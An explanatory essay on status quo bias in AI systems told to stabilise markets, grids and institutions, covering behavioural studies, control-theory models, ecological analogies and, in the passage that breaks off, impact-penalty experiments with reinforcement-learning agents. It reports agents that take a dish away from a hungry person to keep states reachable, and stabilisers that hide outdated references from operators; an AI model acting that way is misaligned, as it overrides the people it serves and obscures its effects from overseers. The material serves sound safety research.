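# Status quo bias in AI systems told to stabilise markets, power grids and institutions

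## What stabilising means and when keeping things as they are is a bias

Status quo bias is the tendency to favour an existing state of affairs more than its merits and the costs of changing it justify. Economists and psychologists have studied it in people since the 1980s. It can also arise in AI systems that operators use to keep something steady, such as share prices, the frequency of a power grid, the supply of credit or public order. Such a system has to treat some state as normal and work against departures from it. Some departures are accidents that nearly everyone wants undone, but others are how a market or society improves. A system that cannot tell the two apart will hold back improvements as well as accidents.

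Suppose a company's shares fall 10% in a day, and an AI trading system has instructions to limit volatility (the size of price swings). It can slow the fall by buying shares, but whether it should depends on why the price is falling. If holders are selling only because others are selling, the fall is transitory, meaning the price would recover by itself, and buying spares people a needless loss. If the company has just lost its largest customer, the fall is permanent because the company is worth less, and anyone who buys shares while the system's purchases prop up the price pays too much.

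A system might use analysts' reports to help judge whether real news lies behind a fall in a share's price. Savor (2012), in *Stock Returns After Major Price Shocks*, examined about 70,000 one-day falls of more than 10% in US shares between 1995 and 2009, after allowing for movements in the wider market. He treated a stock analyst's report within a day of the fall as a sign of real news. Three quarters of the falls had no such report, and those shares gained 7.2% on average over the next 20 trading days, against 0.7% for the shares with a report.

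Savor's regression finds a much smaller reversal, which weakens the case for buying whenever a price falls without news. It estimates that only about a tenth of a no-news move reverses, after pooling rises with falls, giving each trading day equal weight and adjusting for company size and earlier returns. By that estimate, a system that pushed the price all the way back after a 10% no-news fall would overshoot by about nine percentage points.

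Over a longer period, even the direction of later price moves is uncertain. In *Price Shocks, News Disclosures, and Asymmetric Drifts*, Lu, Wang and Wang (2013) followed shares for a year after extreme three-day moves and found that sharp falls led to further falls, and more so when no news accompanied them. They attribute this to disagreement among investors. Pessimists often cannot bet against a share, so optimists set its price, which then falls as opinions converge. The two studies define news differently and cover different shares, so they do not directly contradict each other, but it is not safe to assume that a fall without news is panic.

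The shape of a price movement can also help show whether news caused it. Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, studied minute-by-minute prices of 300 New York shares over five years. Only 1,073 of 106,680 bursts of abnormal price jumps coincided with news, though most major company news comes out when the market is closed. After news, volatility rose sharply at once and then faded. Without news, it built up gradually beforehand and took longer to fade. These profiles were distinct enough to sort individual events fairly well without a news feed. However, the sorting uses volatility from both before and after the jump, and a system that must act in the first minute doesn't yet have the later data.

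### The feedback loop

The trading system works like a thermostat. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and compares it with a reference (also called a setpoint), the level it tries to hold. The gap between the two is the error. If the room is too cold, the thermostat turns on the heating, then measures again. This repeated cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting is a feedback loop. Anything that pushes the temperature away from the reference, such as an open window, is a disturbance, and reducing the size of the resulting temperature changes is damping.

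Choosing a reference value is harder for a market than for a thermostat, because nobody knows the right price of a share in the way that a person knows what temperature they want. Trading is partly how people find out the right price. The reference therefore has to be an estimate, and the easiest one to use is a recent price, such as yesterday's close or last month's average.

The system's own purchases also change the price it measures next. A steady price may mean that the panic has passed, or only that the system is still buying. If the reference is an average of recent prices, the purchases affect the reference too, and the system ends up defending a level it partly created.

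### When caution becomes bias

Preferring to keep things as they are is not always a mistake. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, isolated the bias by changing only which option people already had. Some of their student subjects read that they had inherited cash and could put it into a moderate-risk share, a high-risk share, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of the four, and that switching would cost almost nothing. Across such questions, people chose an option more often when it was already in place. The effect was weaker when they had a strong preference and stronger when they had more options. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a replication with two samples of just over 300 people each, found strong support for the effect in three of the four scenarios it repeated.

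Inertia alone does not establish bias. The test is a comparison with someone who faces the same options but has no status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at a large American pension scheme in which fewer than 2.5% of members changed the split of their contributions in a given year, although changing was free. Yet the choices of new members, who had no earlier choice to keep, mostly differed little from those of old members.

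There are also good reasons to stay put. Samuelson and Zeckhauser list the cost of switching, uncertainty about the alternatives and the cost of working out which is better. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, therefore reserve the term "status quo bias" for an "inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". They describe a survey in which two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable supply than the other, chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the high-reliability group and 58% of the low-reliability group preferred the service they already had. Fewer than 6% of each group preferred the other's service, even though the less reliable one was cheaper. Some customers may have chosen where to live based on the reliability of the supply, but many would have had to do so to produce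 such similar results in both groups.

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. Someone who thinks that raising a quantity would be bad, and that lowering it would be bad too, should be able to explain why its present value is better than the values near it, since most values of most quantities are not. If they can't, they may be suspected of status quo bias. High transition costs or a serious risk of loss can be a good reason to keep the present value.

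A volatility limiter is open to this challenge because it is designed to resist both rises and falls. Its operators can hardly claim that yesterday's price was the best possible one. They can better defend it by arguing that sudden swings do damage whatever the price level. That is a reasonable argument for slowing a price move, but not for preventing it altogether.

Omission bias is different from status quo bias, though people easily confuse the two. *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (Baron and Ritov) defines omission bias as preferring harm from not acting over equal or lesser harm from acting. In most experiments the two biases favour the same choice, because keeping the status quo means doing nothing. *Status-quo and omission biases* (Ritov and Baron) separated them with scenarios in which change would happen unless somebody acted. Subjects still preferred not to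 act, even though inaction brought the change.

A stabiliser has to act to keep things as they are. When a share price is falling, for example, the system has to intervene to preserve yesterday's price. An AI with a pure omission bias would let the price fall, while one with a pure status quo bias would buy. Several experiments have measured a tendency towards inaction in language models, but this does not by itself show that such a model would preserve the status quo when that requires action.

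### Where the problem can enter

At least three problems can make a stabilising AI resist change that it should allow, and each needs a different fix.

One source of bias is the objective. The instruction penalises volatility but not a failure to change, so a price that never moves earns a perfect score. Better information does not help, because a system that knew for certain that the company had lost its largest customer would still score better by slowing the fall in price.

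Another source of bias is a wrong reference. The objective may be sensible, and the system may even try to let permanent changes through, but it has the wrong idea of what is normal. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how this could happen in a welfare office. Applicants who distrust an automated system, or tire of its procedures, stop applying. The software treats the drop in applications as a drop in need, so the figures no longer show the hardship of those who gave up. The paper also argues that early definitions of "suspicious behaviour" can become hard to revise. The scenario has a plausible mechanism but is not a measured effect. Better information would correct a wrong reference, whereas it would not fix a faulty objective.

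The remaining source is the system's learned dispositions, the habits of choice it acquires in training and has regardless of its current instructions. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of human biases. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gave models reports of how people had behaved in experiments and found that the models' choices shifted towards the reported bias. One of the biases was loss aversion, weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, which Samuelson and Zeckhauser count among the causes of status quo bias. It made little difference whether the report described more than 10,000 people or fewer than 50. The effect was smaller, but still present, when copying the bias meant losing money on average.

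Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, found status quo bias among 1,648 people who made decisions through a chatbot. Language models predicting those people's choices reproduced the pattern, which shows that the models can represent the bias but not that they share it.

Even a slight disposition to favour the existing state is worrying, because many organisations use the same few models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that three companies supplied 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. The same slight bias repeated in thousands of systems would not average out, whereas the differing quirks of thousands of officials might.

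### Suppressed change and protected incumbents

"Defending the status quo" can refer to two outcomes that can occur separately. Change that conditions call for may come late or never, or incumbents (established firms, older technologies, office-holders) may keep their position against newcomers.

Suppressing change and favouring incumbents often coincide, as when a system damps the rise of a new firm's shares and so makes it harder for the firm to raise money. But a limiter that slows every price movement also slows the rise of an established firm's shares after good news, which suppresses change without helping the incumbent. Incumbents can also strengthen their position while much else changes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a period of enormous technological change could let regimes entrench themselves, partly through AI surveillance.

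A modest bias may be enough to protect an incumbent, even when no one blocks the vote or forbids a challenger. Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolate from their experiments to an election between two candidates who would split the vote evenly if neither held office. If one of them is the incumbent, that candidate wins by 59% to 41%. They call this a metaphor and do not claim to explain real elections.

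Politics also raises the question of who controls whom. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes voting as a way for the people to keep a government's goals in line with their own, and notes that those in power can also constrain the people, for instance by restricting speech. An instruction to "stabilise the political system" does not specify which of these forms of control to strengthen. When a government loses office after an orderly election, the system is working as it should, even though its state has changed greatly.

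### Which changes deserve to get through

As a working definition, a change is legitimate if it reflects new information or comes through procedures that the affected people accept. A fall in a company's share price after it loses a customer meets the first condition, and a change of government can meet the second.

The definition is contestable because people disagree about what makes an institution legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes the sociologist Max Weber's view that a regime is legitimate if its people believe in it. Many philosophers instead ask whether the regime's power is justified, whatever people believe, and they disagree over whether the justification rests on fair procedures or good results. The entry also reports the philosopher Tommie Shelby's point that institutions often lack legitimacy for oppressed minorities,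 because these groups rightly see the social order as unjust. A majority can accept a procedure that a minority has good reason to reject, so an AI that used acceptance by most people as its criterion would classify the minority's protest as a disturbance.

An arrangement can be stable without being legitimate. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026), a mathematical model of public trust and social disruption, treats an arrangement as stable if it returns to its resting point after a shock. That resting point can be one of low trust, and returning to it does not show that the arrangement is legitimate or desirable. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a proposal for dividing power in an age of AI, scores systems separately on whether they can hold together and whether they are worth preserving.

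### The case for stabilising

Stabilising is still a sound aim, because crashes, blackouts and civil disorder do great harm, often mostly to the people least able to bear it. After one of the falls without news that Savor studied, an investor with savings can wait a month for whatever recovery comes. Someone who has to sell that day to pay the rent takes the whole loss, and the buyer gets the recovery. In a blackout, a rich household may have a generator, while a poor patient who depends on an electric breathing machine may have no backup power. People with money can also leave a city where order has broken down.

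Political philosophers have treated this concern as central. Thomas Hobbes held that a ruler's authority is legitimate as long as the ruler protects the citizens. Bernard Williams held that the first political question is how a state provides security, stability and the conditions for cooperation. He added that, to be legitimate, a state must provide these and also justify *how* it does so.

Change often needs stability too. A new company will struggle to raise money during a financial panic, and a country cannot easily hold a fair election during a riot. The case for stabilising is therefore strong when a disturbance would do harm and then fade. It weakens as the disturbance looks more like a lasting change that people would have to face eventually.

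### What kinds of evidence exist

The best evidence would compare a capable AI told to stabilise a real market, grid or government with a similar AI without that goal, but almost no such evidence exists. Control theory offers the firmest results, because they hold for any controller that fits the equations, but a society may not fit them. Experiments with learning agents test the stabilising objective directly, in small artificial worlds and in simulated grids and markets. Tests of language models provide direct evidence about learned dispositions, but answering a question about a policy is very different from running one. Algorithms already used in finance affect real people, but they are mostly designed for other goals, such as profit.

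The longest record of stabilising comes from human authorities, including governments that bought shares in a crash, regulators that restricted lending or kept failing firms alive, and rulers who put order first. They wanted to stabilise real societies and had the power to try, but they are only analogies for AI systems. An official who props up a failing firm may be protecting a career or trying to win the next election, while an AI might do so only because nobody had told it what a failing firm costs.

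## Control theory: how the reference decides which changes are resisted

Control theory is the engineering mathematics of feedback loops, such as a thermostat's. It can show how a stabilising goal affects warranted change without considering the AI's intelligence or habits.

### A damper on a share price

Suppose that a share's price, left alone, would be f + n. Here f is the warranted level, the price that the company's prospects justify, and n is noise, meaning random pushes that average out to zero and last one period each. A stabiliser cannot see f and n separately. It compares their sum with its reference, r, and removes a fraction k of the gap, so the price that people see is

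x = r + (1 − k)(f + n − r).

This illustration is simpler than any real market. The fraction k is the strength of the controller. At k = 0 the controller does nothing, and at k = 1 the price never leaves the reference.

Suppose r and f are both 100, k is 0.8, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds of the pushes are smaller than 5 points. The stabiliser cuts that standard deviation to 1, as its operators wanted. Then the company wins a contract that permanently raises f to 110, but the price rises only to 102. The stabiliser removes four fifths of both the noise and the rise in f, because the formula treats any movement away from r as a disturbance.

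The same formula can protect incumbents even though it treats all firms alike. Suppose shares in an established firm and a young rival both start at a reference of 100, then the established firm's warranted value rises by 2% while the rival's doubles. The established firm's price goes to 100.4, which is 1.6% less than the share is worth. The rival's price goes to 120, which is 40% less than its share is worth. The formula therefore holds newcomers back more if their prospects are improving faster. It would also prop up a newcomer whose prospects had collapsed, so the advantage to incumbents depends on which firms' prospects are changing and in which direction.

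The best strength depends on what the designers ask the system to minimise. If that is the average squared distance between the price and the reference, k = 1 is always best, however far f has moved.

Suppose they score it instead on the average squared distance between the price and the warranted level. Write D for the error in the reference, f − r. The noise that gets through contributes (1 − k)² × 25 to the score, and the suppressed change contributes k²D². The total is smallest when

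k = 25 / (25 + D²).

The best damping strength is 1 when the reference is accurate, 0.5 when it is off by 5 points, and 0.2 when it is off by 10. A damper fixed at 0.8 does better than no damper as long as the reference is within about 6 points of f. When the reference is off by 10 points, the average squared error is 65 with the damper and 25 without it.

### When the reference follows the price

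An obvious remedy is to let the reference move. Each period, the system could shift r a tenth of the way towards the price it observes:

r′ = r + a(x − r), with a = 0.1.

After f rises to 110, however, the observed price is 102, so the reference moves by a tenth of 2 points instead of a tenth of 10. The gap between f and r shrinks by a(1 − k), or 2%, each period, so it takes about 34 periods to halve. By then the reference is 105 and the price is 106. If the reference followed the undamped level, f + n, the gap would halve in 6.6 periods.

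Stronger damping makes this worse, as the table shows for a = 0.1. The noise column holds the reference fixed.

| Strength k | Standard deviation of the noise in the price | Price just after f rises from 100 to 110 | Periods until the reference has closed half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 110 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 105 | 13.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 102 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 101 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 100.5 | 138 |

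Damping hides the evidence that the reference is out of date. If the operators had set an alarm for any price more than 5 points from the reference, it would stay silent after a 10-point change in the company's value, because damping would keep the price within that range. Investors watching the price would also think the company had barely changed.

A system that records its own actions can recover the evidence. Because it removed four fifths of the gap, it can divide the remaining 2 points by 0.2 and infer that the price would have been 110. Equivalently, its designers could raise a from 0.1 to 0.5, which restores the faster adjustment. But the division multiplies any error in measuring the price by five. Traders also behave differently when they know that a large buyer will support a price, so subtracting the system's own effect does not reveal what they would have paid without it.

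The delay can also end in a sudden price jump. If the stabiliser runs out of money soon after f has risen, or its operators switch it off, the price rises at once from 102 to 110, which is a move of eight times the standard deviation that investors have got used to.

### Separating lasting shifts from noise

Engineers separate permanent from transitory change with a filter, a rule for updating an estimate as noisy measurements come in. The best known is the Kalman filter. In its simplest setting, the local-level model, the true level takes a small, permanent random step each period, and every measurement adds fresh, transitory noise.

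The Kalman filter predicts the next measurement, then adjusts its estimate by a fraction K of the difference between the actual measurement and the prediction. The online text *The Kalman Filter* gives this fraction, the Kalman gain, as P/(P + σ²), where P is the variance of the prediction error and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. A measurement therefore changes the estimate more when the prediction is uncertain and less when the measurement is noisy.

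Over time, P settles at a fixed value. Each measurement shrinks it to (1 − K)P, and the next random step adds the variance of the permanent shocks. These balance when

K = (√(s² + 4s) − s) / 2,

where s is the variance of the permanent shocks divided by that of the noise. At s = 0.01, K is 0.095, and the filter takes about seven periods to absorb half of a lasting shift. At s = 0.1, K is 0.27, and it takes just over two.

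A system tuned on calm data therefore adapts too slowly when conditions start changing faster. Suppose again that the noise has a standard deviation of 5. If s is really 0.1 but the filter still uses the gain for 0.01, its estimates are typically off by about 3.5 points, against 2.6 for a well-tuned filter. The opposite mistake adds less error, since using the higher gain in the calm world raises the typical error from 1.5 points to 2. In this example, designers who don't know how fast the world is changing have some reason to prefer the higher gain. Bank regulators face a similar choice when they judge lending against a slow-moving trend in the ratio of credit to GDP.

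The filter has to use undamped data or correct the data for its own influence. If it treats the damped price as undamped when k = 0.8, a gain of 0.095 has the effect of a gain of 0.019. That would be the right gain only if the permanent shocks had about 1/27 of their actual variance.

Even a well-tuned gain suits some kinds of change better than others. The tutorial *State-space models* contrasts the local-level model, where the average drifts all the time, with one where it makes a few abrupt changes. A company that loses its largest customer changes value abruptly. A filter built for drift adjusts its estimate by the usual fraction of the surprise, even if the surprise is far too large to be noise. A better design would allow for jumps and use evidence outside the price, such as the analysts' reports that Savor used.

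### Controllers that leave no gap

The damper with k = 0.8 lets a fifth of every lasting change through. In most engineering this is a fault. A car whose cruise control worked that way would run slightly too slow all the way up a hill. The usual fix is integral action, in which the controller adds up its past errors and pushes in proportion to the running total. As long as the car is too slow, the total and the push keep growing, and they stop growing only when the average error is zero.

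The same correction applied to the share price would suppress warranted change completely. Let the price be f + n + u, where u is the stabiliser's push, and suppose that each period u moves by a fifth of the gap between price and reference, in the direction that closes the gap. After f rises to 110, the price (ignoring noise) is 110, then 108, then 106.4, and its distance from the reference halves about every three periods. It settles at the reference of 100, with u at −10.

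Integral action therefore removes permanent changes most thoroughly and lets much of the brief noise through. A worked example in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) shows the same pattern in a loop that integrates the error twice. By the paper's formula, the loop reduces a disturbance with a period of about a minute to 1% of its size and removes a constant one entirely. It amplifies disturbances with periods shorter than about six seconds by up to 15%.

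Holding to a fixed reference is ideal for cruise control, because the driver has chosen the speed and the hill has no bearing on whether it was the right one. It works badly for a share price when the reference is in doubt. A very capable controller would make the problem worse, because it would hold the price at a reference of 100 with less visible effort.

Integral action does, however, record the error in the reference, because its running total ends up equal to that error. Operators who watch only the price see a steady 100 and miss that the push has settled at −10. A push that stays on one side of zero for a long time is a sign that the reference is wrong. A sensible safeguard would be to make the system report its push as prominently as its results, and to review the reference when the push stops averaging out to zero.

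### Less movement here, more movement there

So far the damper has acted instantly, but a real one has to wait for data. Suppose it removes four fifths of the *previous* period's gap, because that is the latest one it has measured. When f rises to 110, the price goes to 110 for one period and then drops to 102, so the damper still suppresses most of the lasting change. But the noise is new each period, so subtracting four fifths of the last push adds a second source of movement without cancelling the current one. The standard deviation of the noise in the price is 6.4, compared with 5 when there is no damper.

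The delayed damper shrinks swings whose cycle is longer than about five and a half periods and enlarges faster ones. It reduces very slow swings to a fifth of their size. If a price alternates between rising and falling each period, the damper makes its swings 1.8 times as large.

Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, found that a trade-off of this kind constrains a very wide range of feedback systems. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. Below 1, the controller is helping, and above 1 it is making things worse. Bode's sensitivity integral is

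∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0,

taken over all frequencies from zero upwards. The logarithm means that halving the disturbances in one band of frequencies costs as much as doubling them in another band of the same width. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the surface down in one place raises it elsewhere. In a lecture to control engineers, Stein (2003) compared the designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt around but never get rid of any.

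The result requires the loop to be linear, meaning that doubling a disturbance doubles the response, and its properties must not change over time. The system must be stable both on its own and under control. The loop's response to fast signals must also fall off steeply enough (it needs at least two more poles than zeros). Chen explains in *Principles of feedback design* that practical mechanical systems respond weakly to fast signals. For example, a motor often takes a force as its input and produces a position, and a heavy object hardly moves when the force on it reverses many times a second.

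Where the fall-off is less steep, feedback can do more good than harm overall, as in the example by Emami-Naeini and de Roover, where the integral is −π/2. They trace this total to how much faster the system responds with control than without. Stein warns against relying on such cases, or on spreading the harm thinly over an endless range of high frequencies, because no physical device responds faithfully above some frequency.

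If the system is unstable without control, so that departures from the resting point grow, the integral is positive and the harm must outweigh the benefit. Stein's example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some conditions, an error in its pitch would double about every 0.12 seconds without control, and its structure and computers limited how fast the controls could respond. He calculated that any controller meeting the requirements would have to amplify some disturbances by a factor of at least about 1.75. None of the several teams that tried found an acceptable design, so the aircraft flew with relaxed safety margins.

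This matters for AI because the limit holds for every controller within the conditions. A more intelligent stabiliser can choose better where to put the extra movement, but it can reduce that movement only with faster data and faster action. The limit is also most severe where people most want stability. In a bank run, each withdrawal prompts more withdrawals, so deviations grow by themselves, much as the X-29's did. Stein adds that a large enough shock will overwhelm any controller with limited power that is trying to hold an unstable system.

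Nobody has shown that a stock market or a political system meets Bode's conditions, and neither is likely to meet them exactly, because people learn and change their plans. The effect of delay is more likely to carry over. A stabiliser that acts on old information can both suppress lasting change and add short-term volatility.

### Lakes, fisheries and forests

Ecologists have studied what happens when managers hold a living system steady for decades. The classic account, *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996), argues that reducing the natural variation in an ecosystem makes it less able to absorb outside shocks, and that crises follow.

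Much of their argument is about the managers. They say early success leads an agency to lose sight of its original purpose, cut research and monitoring, and concentrate on controlling more efficiently. Industries invest on the assumption that the control will continue, and society demands more of it. The underlying ecological change goes unnoticed. Similarly, an operator in the share-price model might see the price steady at 102, conclude that the problem was solved, and stop checking f. Their evidence is a set of cases, which can show that the pattern occurs but not how often.

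Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) tested part of the argument in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, using computer models of a lake, a fish population and a cattle range. Each system can collapse into a worse state that may be hard to recover from. The lake, modelled on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, turns from clear to murky when too much phosphorus flows in. In the model, a sewage plant manager offset recent shocks with small, brief changes in the discharge. This reduced variation over cycles shorter than about six years but increased it over longer ones, and the lake spent less time clear.

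On the cattle range, smoothing the grass supply from year to year made the grass collapse with fewer cattle. Doing the opposite and accepting more variation kept the grass plentiful at every stocking level tested. Fish stocks also collapsed under lighter fishing when managers smoothed the catch, though smoothing there also raised the average catch slightly, which accounts for part of the harm.

Carpenter and colleagues compare this shift from fast to slow variation with Bode's result, but they acknowledge that no equally complete theory covers systems with tipping points. In the share-price example, the damped price always recovers once the stabiliser stops, whereas in their models a lake that has crossed its threshold may stay murky. Another drawback they list is lost information, since smoothing removes the warning signs that a system is becoming fragile.

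Forest fires show what happens when a controller can stop small disturbances but not large ones. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, simulated thousands of fires that differed only in how firefighters responded. Crews can easily put out mild fires but can hardly ever put out the fiercest, so the fires that remain are fierce. This effect is immediate and occurs before unburned wood builds up. Under the heaviest suppression, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% when nobody fought the fires. The share of each fire that burned severely more than doubled.

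Suppression still reduced the total area burned. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports that strong active firefighting cut it by up to about 89% in other simulations, of Mediterranean landscapes. The policy works as its supporters intend for most people in most years, but it leaves a smaller number of much worse fires.

Kreider and colleagues also simulated crews that let mild fires burn and concentrated on the more intense ones they could still contain. This lowered the severe share by about 15% compared with no firefighting. A market stabiliser could copy this by ignoring small price moves and resisting only large ones. The analogy is weak, however, because everybody agrees that a severe fire is bad, while a large price move may be the right response to major news.

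### When resisting change is right

Damping is still useful when the reference is accurate. The model's best strength is then 1, and any weaker setting lets in noise for no benefit. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, accepts that steady performance is a natural concern for a device built for specific tasks in a narrow, predictable range of conditions. The frequency of a power grid fits that description. Engineers chose 50 or 60 cycles a second, equipment depends on it, and letting the frequency vary would not reveal a better value. The grid's layout (which lines connect to which) is a more doubtful reference, yet some simulated grid controllers have instructions to return to a default layout.

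Holling and Meffe trace the trouble to using such methods outside their proper range. Command and control assumes a problem that is well-bounded, clearly defined, fairly simple and roughly linear. We can reasonably ask which of these conditions hold for any proposed AI stabiliser. Perhaps most of them hold for an hour of panic selling in one share, but they plainly don't for a country's politics over ten years, where people disagree about the reference itself.

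Modern systems can adapt their reference, as the Kalman filter shows, so a defender can also argue that a fixed one is just bad engineering. But the designer still has to supply a view of how fast the world changes, or a way of learning it. Ecologists call their approach to this problem adaptive management. Carpenter advises allowing variability, learning from it and trying alternatives that seem safe (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2015). Holling and Sundstrom (2015), in *Adaptive Management a Personal History*, count the ability to learn from disturbance as part of resilience.

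In the share-price model, the system can learn the warranted level with little disruption by switching the damper off now and then. The average price over four undamped periods has a standard deviation of 2.5, which is precise enough to reveal a 10-point change in that level. The system does not have to estimate its own influence, and traders face only four periods of ordinary noise. Switching off would be harder to defend in the middle of a panic, or for a power grid, where a few seconds without control could cause a blackout.

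Another defence of status quo bias is that it helps decision makers allow for what linear models leave out. Acosta, Smith and Kreinovich make this argument in a report listed in the University of Texas at El Paso's *Abstracts of 2019 Reports* (2019). Many real systems are too complicated for anyone to compute the best way to control them, so analysts use simplified models, often linear ones. The resulting advice tends to be unrealistic, but it becomes more realistic if analysts tone it down and stay closer to the present state.

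Suppose that moving a tax rate by d points brings a benefit of 2d − 0.1d², but an AI's linear model predicts 2d. According to the model, the largest possible move is best. The model's error is 0.1d², so halving the move from 10 points to 5 halves the predicted benefit but cuts the error by three quarters, from 10 to 2.5. An AI that knows its model is a straight-line approximation therefore has good reason to take small steps and measure again after each.

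But this argument supports only taking small steps, not never moving. It also applies most clearly to changes that the controller proposes. When a company's value rises because of a new contract, the change comes from outside, and the stabiliser's attempt to hold the price down is the intervention with uncertain effects. A defender could reply that the controller's model is most accurate near the system's present state, so it should keep the system there. This reply is persuasive for an aircraft, which becomes uncontrollable outside a certain range of flight conditions, but weaker for a market, where people can still trade perfectly well at a price that is new to the stabiliser.

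Caution about models also has a drawback, which the same three researchers describe in a companion report on systems engineers who keep their chosen hypothesis until the data disprove it. In their simple example, this habit doubles the number of experiments the engineers need before they switch to a better hypothesis. A reference is a hypothesis about what is normal, so a stabiliser that keeps its reference until the evidence against it is overwhelming will also be slow to switch to a better one, and its own damping makes that evidence harder to see.

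## Experiments with agents penalised for changing their surroundings

Unlike the share-price damper, which followed a formula its designers wrote, a learning agent works out its own behaviour from the rewards it gets. Since about 2018, researchers have tested what happens when those rewards include a penalty for changing the world. They wanted a robot that could carry a box across a room without breaking a vase, even if its instructions didn't mention vases. Although they weren't trying to stabilise anything, their penalty works much like a stabilising goal because it penalises departures from some normal state.

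### The impact penalty

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, and actions that earn more reward become more likely. An impact penalty takes reward away when the agent's surroundings differ from a baseline, the state that serves as the standard of comparison. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the total reward at each step as

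task reward − β · d(s; s′),

where s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is the baseline, and d measures how far apart they are. The number β sets how much the penalty counts against the task. It should be high enough that the agent walks round a vase, which costs only a little time, but low enough that it still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

The experiments compare three baselines for measuring how much an agent has changed its surroundings. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

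Suppose an agent starts work on Monday, the owner repaints the room on Tuesday, and the agent moves a chair on Wednesday. On Thursday, the starting-state baseline has the old paint and the chair in its old place. The inaction baseline has the new paint and the chair in its old place. The stepwise baseline has the new paint and the chair in its new place.

The designer must also choose the deviation measure, d. A simple one is unreachability, which is how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. It hits its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which counts the states that the agent can no longer reach:

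d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all N possible states x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. A discounted version also counts a state as partly lost if it now takes longer to reach.

A room with two vases has four possible states, since each vase is either intact or broken. An agent can reach all four from the intact room. Once it breaks the first vase, it can reach only two, the current state and the one with both vases broken. It can no longer reach half of the states, so the penalty against an intact baseline is 0.5. Breaking both vases leaves only one reachable state and raises the penalty to 0.75, whereas the unreachability penalty would be 1 in either case.

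They also tested attainable utility, which measures changes in how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals.

### The dish on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues ran their tests in gridworlds, grids in which an agent moves one square at a time or stays put. One of them, Sushi, is a restaurant with a conveyor belt that moves one square after each of the agent's actions. If the dish on the belt reaches the end, a hungry person will eat it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. One route leaves the dish alone, and another goes through the dish's square and takes the dish off the belt. The routes are equally short, so the task gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

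The agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each state and updates it with experience. It trained for 10,000 episodes and stopped exploring for the last 1,000. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each design. They tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept whichever best achieved what a designer would really want.

| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
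|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
| Relative reachability | Takes the dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
| Attainable utility | Takes the dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |

The two designs that took the dish scored 0, even with the best value of β, on a scale where 1 means leaving the dish alone. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The penalty was meant to prevent harm, but in these designs it made the agent more likely to deprive somebody of a meal. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

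The agent takes the dish away to keep more states within reach, because once the person has eaten, it can never again reach a state in which the dish is whole. The formula counts that as a loss compared with the starting state, regardless of who caused it. The same penalty applies to any irreversible choice that somebody else makes, such as demolishing a house or dissolving a company. The inaction baselines avoid the problem because the person eats the dish in the comparison world too.

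Unreachability did well here only because it is crude. The agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and does not affect its choices. In another gridworld, the same crudeness led the agent to push a box into a corner, and it could not get the box back out.

Because the two routes in Sushi are equally short, even a tiny penalty can determine which one the agent chooses. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) lengthened the route on which the agent takes the dish. They also replaced the penalty with a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks. Without a baseline, the agent still interfered once per episode on average, and with an inaction baseline it never did. When small neural networks estimated the bonus, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline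 and 0.05 times with the inaction baseline.

The 2020 paper also gives a formal test for an incentive to interfere. An agent has this incentive if, with the task reward removed, it can earn more by departing from its default behaviour than by following it. A system whose only job is to keep things steady always operates under the test's conditions, because it has no other task.

A two-state example from the paper shows how strong the incentive can be. By default, the world will change irreversibly from an old state to a new one, but the agent can hold it back. Waiting costs little, since the agent can still allow the change later, whereas allowing it now rules out the old state for good. The agent does better by blocking the change whenever

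F(old) > (1 − γ) · F(new),

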